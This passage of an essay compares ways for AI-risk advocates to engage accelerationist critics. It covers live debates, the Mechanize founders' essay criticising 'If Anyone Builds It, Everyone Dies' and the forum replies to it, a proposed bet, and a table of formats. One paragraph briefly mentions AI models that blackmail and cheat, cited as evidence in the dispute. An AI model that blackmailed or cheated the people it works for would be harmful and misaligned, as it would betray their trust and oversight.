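*Debate experiments* favours giving control to one knowledgeable questioner. Its author tried "courtly" debates, in which a king set the topic, two knights argued about it and a fool asked questions, and thought the role-playing made debaters less protective of their positions. Even better was a panel on the future of the Democratic Party, where Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessOnline, chose the questions and who should answer them. The author concluded that the choice of questioner matters a great deal, and praised Dwarkesh Patel for pressing his guests. This is one organiser's impression of his own events, but it fits the debate in which Patel got Hotz to abandon a claim that Yudkowsky had let pass.

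### The Mechanize essay and its replies

A written exchange removes interruptions. In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy, published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a long criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They said they chose the book because the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to. Matthew Barnett describes himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to accelerate AI.

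Barnett and colleagues dispute the book's comparison between training an AI and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that a trained AI's desires will be just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain little of what its brain will learn, while *gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter in the network. They argue that training is therefore more like bringing up a child, whose values are easier to predict. People who grow up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, for example, generally condemn it too.

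A reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gave a good answer to the claim that developers have much finer control than evolution had. Developers can alter every parameter, but they do it through a fairly simple measure of error and a fixed rule for reducing it, and instructions that simple would fit into a genome. They don't know which parameters to change to produce a particular desire. This weakens the claim about control, but it doesn't show that AIs will have alien goals.

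The essay also argues that the book's examples of bad behaviour by AIs, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, are human failings and not signs of alien desires. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. copied the essay and inserted objections after the passages they concerned. One objection was that several models have had an obsession with spirals that nobody can easily explain as human. Another was that human desires would not be reassuring anyway, given what the Nazis did. A reader on the EA Forum similarly thought that a superintelligence with ordinary selfish desires would be dangerous. Another reader replied that this may be true but is a different argument from the book's.

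Some replies made concessions that debaters rarely make on stage. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments look worse. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* agrees with the essay that predictions about superintelligence need a theory with evidence behind it. The post also treats advocates' disagreement over how AI would cause harm as a reason to be wary of high probabilities of doom, though not as strong evidence that the risk is low.

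Much of the EA Forum discussion was about money. One reader found it hard to trust people whose business depends on accelerating AI. Another said the same suspicion would apply to Yudkowsky, whose institute depends on donors who fear AI. A long argument about his pay followed. Barnett replied that he had argued against AI risk in public since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Yudkowsky explained that a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so he could afford to change his mind. A reader who admired the essay regretted that so few people had discussed its content.

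So writing doesn't prevent personal attacks. But readers who wanted to read about gradient descent could skip the argument about salaries, whereas people watching Yudkowsky and 47F had to listen to whoever was talking.

A different weakness of written exchanges is that each side chooses which version of the other's view to answer. One reader wished that Barnett and colleagues had addressed the best argument for doom, not only the one in the book. Another warned that people who improve an opponent's argument can end up with a view the opponent doesn't hold. In a live debate, the opponent can correct that mistake immediately.

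Two readers of the essay discussed a bet, which would test a challenger better than escrow does. Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make money worthless has no reason to take an ordinary bet, because the winnings would be useless. The sceptic therefore offered to pay $1,000 upfront. If the world was still recognisable at the end of 2034, the other reader would pay back twice that amount, adjusted for growth in global shares. They had to allow for the risk of default, which the sceptic guessed was about 25%, and the other reader put off a decision. Even so, they discussed a specific date and amount, which Hotz and Yudkowsky never did. However, an audience would have to wait years for the result.

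### Answering without an opponent

An advocate can also answer accelerationist arguments without involving the people who make them. In *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, Shapira spends about 34 minutes of an interview doing this. No accelerationist gains standing or a chance to interrupt, and the advocate can cover the objections in a sensible order. But he may answer an easy version of each one. Reading the Mechanize essay first would make that less likely, though he could still miss a reply its writers would have made.

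Speaking directly to the public lets advocates make their case first and leaves opponents to respond, as the Mechanize founders did to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An advocate on a programme like *Dr. Phil* also has little reason to bring up e/acc with viewers who have never heard of it.

Silence works best against a challenger few people would otherwise hear. It works less well against one who will reach the same audience anyway, as the experiments on vaccine deniers suggest. An advocate who ignores a challenger can still address his arguments. Yudkowsky could have ignored 47F's taunts and explained elsewhere why he thinks an unpredictable future can still be deadly.

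The options compare roughly as follows. The ratings are judgements from the cases above, since no study has tested the options against each other.

| Option | Reach | Accuracy | Openings for aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live debate | Both sides' followers, if the opponent has any | Errors are hard to check at the time, but each side can correct the other | Many, unless a moderator or the rules prevent them |
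| Written exchange | Mostly people who already follow the dispute | Best, because both sides can quote and check | Personal attacks in the comments, but no interruptions |
| Answering arguments without their authors | The advocate's or host's audience | Depends on how fairly the advocate states them | Few |
| Speaking directly to the public | Potentially the largest | Depends on the advocate and the interviewer | Few at the time, though opponents can attack later |
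| Silence | None | Leaves errors uncorrected | Taunts about cowardice |

An advocate can combine these. Someone invited to debate Verdon might first propose an exchange of essays, then debate him on stage with a questioner who has read the essays. If Verdon switched between a modest claim and a bold one, the questioner could quote what he wrote. If he refused to write anything, the advocate could answer his manifesto instead.
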